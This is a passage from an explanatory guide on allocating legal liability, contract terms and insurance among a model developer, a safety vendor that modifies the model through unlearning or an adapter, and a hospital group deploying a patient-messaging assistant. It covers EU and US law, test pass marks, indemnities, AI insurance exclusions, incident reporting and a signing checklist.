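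Under EU product liability law, a developer that hosts the modified model is probably responsible for the vendor's change even if it never reads the test results. Refusing to read them would therefore gain it almost nothing, and would prevent it from catching the wrong isolation advice before a patient is harmed.

Supervision increases the developer's legal risk more in the United States. Under the rule on component parts, a developer that provides a standard fine-tuning service can argue that it took no substantial part in designing the hospital's assistant. That argument fails if the developer's engineers choose the adapter's strength and adjust the hospital's system prompt. A developer that promises to check the vendor's work for safety also risks a negligence claim under section 324A if it checks carelessly and the hospital relies on the check.

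A developer could limit this problem by separating the security check from the safety check. Its own staff would check that the vendor's code can't copy the weights, reverse the sign of λ or weaken the model's general protections. An independent evaluator, paid by the hospital group, would check whether the assistant gives patients good advice. Aviation is similar in that a public authority can approve outside changes to an aircraft without the maker's approval. In the United States, this division would give the developer a better defence against claims about the advice. Under EU law, the developer would probably still have control, but the evaluator's report would help it recover its losses from the vendor.

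Some developers will prefer a standard service with no review of individual changes because it is cheap and looks neutral. When the changes affect replies to suicidal patients, skipping that review is bad for everyone, though it may help the developer's legal position in the United States.

### What the hospital group should ask for

In the closed variant, the hospital group should first ask whether it needs unlearning. Unlearning has a clear advantage over a filter when a model's weights are open, because anyone who holds them can run the model without the filter, but here only the developer holds them. A filter on questions and answers about dangerous pathogens also can't damage the model's advice on infection control, and it keeps working if the hospital later fine-tunes the model on discharge letters. Filters can miss disguised requests, so a specialist should test this one. If it lets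 too much through, the group can then ask for unlearning.

That leaves the adapter, which the developer can train on the vendor's examples without showing anyone the model's internals. The group should ask for these terms:

- The developer keeps the adapter separate from the original weights and logs every training run and change of settings.
- The developer stores the original, each delivered version and the software needed to run them for ten years, and can restart any of them within 30 days of a request.
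- The vendor, the group and an independent evaluator get at least 20 business days to test each version before patients use it, with the filters on and off.
- The developer doesn't store or analyse the test prompts that the group has withheld from the vendor.
- The developer gives at least six months' notice before it replaces or retires the model, and the group can test the replacement during that time.
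- The group can return to the last approved version at any time. The developer can suspend the model in a security emergency but must tell the group immediately, so that nurses can take over the messages.

Storage would cost very little. Restarting an old version is the expensive part, so the developer may reasonably charge for it.

If the group does need unlearning, the vendor should do it on the developer's machines in a secured environment. The developer would review the code beforehand, give the vendor's engineers accounts that expire when the job ends, and limit how much data can leave the environment each day. The developer should save the unlearned model before adding the adapter, so that the effects of unlearning and the adapter can be tested separately later.

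The group can compromise on most of this. It could accept 15 days of testing, or let the developer run the vendor's code instead of admitting the vendor's staff. It shouldn't give up the stored copy of the original. If the developer will neither keep one nor deposit one with a neutral third party, the group would do better to use the open-weight model and keep the copy itself.

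## Writing the agreement between developer, vendor and deployer

The contract can set which company reimburses which after a patient is compensated, but it can't reduce her claim under the EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) or transfer one company's regulatory duties to another. The directive also lets someone who has taken over her rights, such as a health insurer that paid for her treatment, bring the claim.

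With an open-weight model, the vendor and the hospital group sign the contract, and the original developer's terms are in the licence. With a closed model, the developer has to sign too, and the group should check which of the developer's companies it is contracting with. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with an Irish company, and everyone else contracts with an American one. A group with hospitals on both sides of the Atlantic might need the same promises from both companies.

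### The change, the promised result and the records

The contract should identify each file the vendor receives by its hash, and specify the method for each job and the weights or added files the vendor may alter. It should also list the behaviours that must change and those that must stay the same. If it lists only the changes, the vendor could damage the model's infection-control advice and still fulfil its terms.

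If the vendor promises only reasonable skill, it owes the group nothing unless it was careless. If it promises a result, it is liable for missing that result however careful it was. No vendor can sensibly promise that a model is safe, but it can promise a score on an agreed test. For the suicide-response adapter, the clause might read:

> The delivered version will miss no more than 29 of 4,000 messages that the group has withheld from the vendor. An independent clinician will grade the replies without knowing which version produced them.

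The clause also needs a limit on retries. With three attempts on fresh messages, a version that really misses 1% would have about a 12% chance of passing by luck (1 − 0.96³), up from 4% with one attempt. The group might allow two attempts and then require a refund.

Each company should keep its records for at least ten years after the last delivery, because a substantial modification restarts the period in which a patient can sue. The vendor keeps its training data, settings and test results. The group keeps every version of the model and a log of which version was used in each conversation. Logging also matters because a court will presume that a product was defective if the law requires it to record its operation and it can't.

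### Warranties and licences

A warranty is a promise that something is true. The vendor should warrant facts that the group can't check for itself. For example, the vendor should warrant that it has handed over all its test results, including the bad ones, and that it had the right to use its training data. That right is easy to overlook when another AI model wrote the training examples. OpenAI's *Business Terms* limit the use of its models' output to train other models, with exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for some classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. A vendor that trained an open-weight model on supportive replies written by GPT-6 might therefore have breached those terms.

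The original developer warrants nothing under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Apache 2.0 also requires modified files to carry "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". It lets a vendor offer its own warranty, but the vendor must then indemnify the model's contributors (repay their losses) if that warranty leads to a claim against them. So a vendor that guarantees the hospital a safer version of an Apache-licensed model must also cover the original developer's losses from claims caused by that guarantee, and should include this risk in its price.

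Developers of closed models offer some indemnities. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's Vertex AI indemnify customers against claims of intellectual property infringement, but not against claims for injury or death. These indemnities would not cover the hospital group if a patient sued over an injury.

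Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, even this narrow indemnity doesn't apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. A hospital that switched off a filter so that the assistant could talk frankly about suicide might lose it. The indemnity also lapses if someone modifies the output or combines it with another company's product, which could easily include a vendor's software that rewrites replies. This exclusion refers to modified output, not a modified model, so fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service doesn't obviously end the indemnity, though the customer does need the right to use its fine-tuning files.

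### Who repays whom

Once one company has compensated the patient, the Directive lets it pursue the other liable companies under national law. Without an agreed split, a court would divide the loss by its own rules, often according to fault. The contract can replace that uncertainty with fixed shares for each kind of fault. These would be reasonable shares to start from in the open-weight case:

| What tests on the stored versions show | Vendor | Hospital group |
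| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor's work introduced the fault | 70% | 30%, because it approved the release |
| The original had the fault, and the vendor missed the promised score | 70% | 30% |
| The original had the fault, and the vendor met the promised score | 0% | 100% |
| The fault returned after the group retrained the model | 0%, if the vendor had warned of this | 100% |

The group agreed to a test that allows 29 misses in 4,000, so it accepted that the assistant will fail some patients. The third row is therefore less harsh on the group than it may look.

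In court, the vendor and the group would each gain by blaming the other, and the patient's lawyers could use whatever they said. They can avoid some of this by agreeing that, after the patient's case is over, an independent evaluator will run the stored versions and decide which row applies. Until then, they can defend the case together.

Small vendors can ask for more protection. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that builds software into its product can give up its right to recover from the maker of a defective software component, if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. EU law defines these as enterprises with fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies, so a large company can't qualify by setting up a small subsidiary. A start-up that outgrows the limits keeps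 its protection for versions it has already delivered.

The waiver stops the group from recovering from the vendor, but the patient can still sue the vendor, and the waiver gives the vendor no right to recover from the group. A small vendor therefore needs an indemnity as well, or the final loss will depend on which company the patient sues. The group should be reluctant to agree to either, since a vendor that will never bear the loss has less reason to test carefully. A reasonable compromise is to waive only the part of a claim that exceeds the vendor's insurance.

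Ordinary caps on liability are probably still valid for larger vendors, because the Directive only forbids limits that affect the injured person. A party challenging such a cap could argue that the express permission for small firms implies a ban for larger ones.

Standard liability caps are low. OpenAI's terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes such caps as typical. If the hospital group paid €300,000 a year, such a cap would cover 15% of a €2 million award. The group should ask its vendor for a separate, higher cap on injury claims, at least equal to the vendor's insurance, because a lower cap would mostly protect the insurer. Under national law, a cap is often unenforceable when the harm results from deliberate or grossly careless conduct.

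### What insurers excluded and offered in 2026

Ordinary liability policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another, CG 35 08, excludes generative AI from products and completed work cover (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026), which a vendor relies on after delivery.

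Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system or model that can create "content or responses". The hospital's modified model meets that definition. An injury caused by an adapter still arises out of the model it changes, even though the adapter can't create content by itself.

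The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional services. Allen reports that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A safety vendor whose policy includes it could be paying for insurance that covers almost none of its work.

It's unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and Allen puts the approval rate among state regulators at over 80%. But insurers may not use the exclusions once they're approved. AIG obtained permission and says it has no current plans to use it. In July an executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the new forms. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect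 fears about AI insurance to prove exaggerated, partly because existing policies are already paying some claims. They may be right about the market as a whole, but that won't help a group whose vendor has a policy that excludes AI claims. The group should read the policy itself, including every exclusion, before it signs the agreement.

Specialist insurers fill part of the gap. Armilla AI (2026) sells a separate AI liability policy with limits of up to $25 million per organisation, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers limits of up to $50 million. According to Armilla's announcement, its policy covers financial loss, property damage and regulatory violations, and now extends to traditional general liability. General liability cover normally includes bodily injury, but Armilla doesn't list it, so a hospital's vendor should get this confirmed in writing. Munich Re's aiSure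 pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level, so it fits the promised score well, but the group would still need cover for injuries.

A loss can also have overlapping causes. If an attacker tampers with the vendor's training data and the model then gives dangerous advice, a cyber insurer and an AI insurer could each say the other should pay. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a combined product with preset rules for dividing such losses.

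Two details of the vendor's insurance policy matter as much as the size of its limit. A vendor that sells the same modified model to ten hospitals may have one annual limit for all of them, and a single bad update could exhaust it. Some policies are also "claims-made", paying only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If the vendor closes and a patient sues five years later, there is no cover unless someone has bought an extension.

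### A €2 million award

Suppose the unlearning leads to wrong isolation advice at one of the group's EU hospitals, and a patient catches an infection that badly harms her. A court orders the vendor and the group to pay her €2 million jointly. Their contract assigns 70% of the loss to the vendor and 30% to the group, so the vendor's share is €1.4 million and the group's is €600,000. The vendor's insurance covers only €1 million.

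The patient will probably collect the full amount from the hospital group. The group then claims €1.4 million from the vendor, whose insurer pays €1 million. The vendor must pay the other €400,000 itself. If it is insolvent, the group bears that loss too and pays €1 million in total, half the award, although its contractual share was 30%.

The table shows who pays in the end if the patient collects from the group. It leaves out any insurance the group has.

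| Situation | Vendor's insurer | Vendor | Hospital group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor can pay its full share | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| The vendor is insolvent | €1,000,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| The vendor is insolvent, and €250,000 in legal costs counted towards the insurance limit | €750,000 | €0 | €1,250,000 |
| The contract caps the vendor's liability at €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 | €1,700,000 |
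| The vendor is insolvent, and its policy excludes AI | €0 | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| The vendor is a small enterprise, and the group waived recourse | €0 | €0 | €2,000,000 |

The vendor is fully insured for awards up to its insurance limit divided by its share of the award, here €1 million / 0.7, or about €1.43 million. To cover its share of a €2 million award, it would need a limit of €1.4 million, plus legal costs if those count towards the limit.

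When the vendor is insolvent, national law determines whether the insurer's money goes to the group or the vendor's other creditors. The group can improve its position by having the insurer name it as an additional insured. If no liable company can pay the patient, the Directive allows EU countries to compensate her through a public or industry scheme but doesn't require them to.

### Changes after delivery

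The contract should specify who may change the model next and who must test it afterwards. These terms should apply whether the hospital's staff retrain the model on discharge letters or compress it. To run the model on cheaper machines, staff might store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the file from 140 gigabytes to about 35 but rounds every weight. In the earlier fine-tuning example, training moved a weight from 0.800 to 0.797. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01, both values become 0.80 and the change disappears. Compression could therefore bring back some of the hazardous biology knowledge without any retraining.

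Changing a system's settings may shift its risks even if nobody touches its code or data. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that uses controls the seller provided to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. The hospital could also change the risks by turning down the adapter's strength or raising the threshold for alerting a nurse. The contract should list the permitted range for each setting and treat anything outside it as a new version.

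When the developer of an open-weight model releases a new version, the group's copy stays the same. Under the Directive, the old version isn't defective merely because a better one exists. But if the developer has fixed a dangerous weakness, the group will struggle to justify running the old version for long. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, so the contract should require the vendor to review each new release within, say, 30 days and quote a price for repeating its work.

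The developer of a closed model may change the model that the vendor's work depends on. In a 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, with 30 days' written notice. That may be too little time to retest the model, since a clinician grading 4,000 replies at one minute each would need more than eight working days. An update can also add abilities, such as using outside tools without being asked. The group should require new features to stay off until it has tested them.

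The vendor may also go out of business. The group should have a neutral third party hold the vendor's training data, code and settings, and release them if the vendor closes or stops supporting the model. The group also needs a licence that lets another firm use these materials. Without the materials and the licence, a new vendor would have to start again from the original model.

### Incidents and withdrawal

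Hospital staff will usually see a failure first, but the vendor may learn of the same fault from another customer. The agreement should require each to tell the other about a fault within a day or two, because the legal deadlines are short. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider, here the hospital group, must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. If the assistant is a medical device, injuries and deaths go through the EU's medical device reporting system instead, which has similar deadlines. The group can't delay its report even if the vendor disputes the cause.

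American state laws on AI incidents mostly concern developers of the largest models. Allen notes that Illinois now requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set the same deadline from January 2027. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These laws target catastrophic risks, such as the theft of a dangerous model, so a missed suicidal message usually wouldn't qualify. In the closed variant, the developer might still have to report something the hospital noticed first, so the group should pass on serious incidents at once. If the assistant counts as a medical device under US federal law, a hospital must separately report, within ten working days, a death that the device may have caused.

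The group should be able to withdraw the model at any time without asking the vendor. The vendor stays liable to patients for as long as the group uses its work, so it should be able to demand in writing that the group stop using a dangerous version. If the group carries on, the group should bear the losses from that point. Neither company should delay a withdrawal for fear of how it will look in court. An EU court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but the recall doesn't by itself create a presumption that it was.

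### Checklist before signing

| Subject | What the contract should settle |
| --- | --- |
| Parties | The legal entity that signs for each company in each region |
| Change | File hashes, methods, what the vendor may alter, and what must stay the same |
| Result | The test, pass mark, grader, number of attempts, and refund |
| Records | Who keeps each version, the training data, test results and logs, for at least ten years after the last delivery |
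| Warranties | Full disclosure of test results, and rights to the training data |
| Licence | Notices on changed files, limits on names, and any duty to indemnify the original developer |
| Shares | A percentage for each kind of fault, and an evaluator to decide which applies |
| Small vendor | Whether the group waives recourse, up to what amount, and what happens if the patient sues the vendor first |
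| Cap | A separate limit for injury claims, no lower than the vendor's insurance |
| Insurance | Bodily injury, AI exclusions, shared limits, legal costs, and claims made after the policy ends |
| Later changes | Who may retrain, compress or adjust the model, and which tests follow |
| Developer's updates | Who reviews them, how quickly, and who pays to repeat the vendor's work |
| Incidents | Notice within two days, and who reports to which authority |
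| Withdrawal | Who can stop the model, and who pays if the group ignores a warning |
| Vendor's failure | Who holds its code and data, and who may use them |
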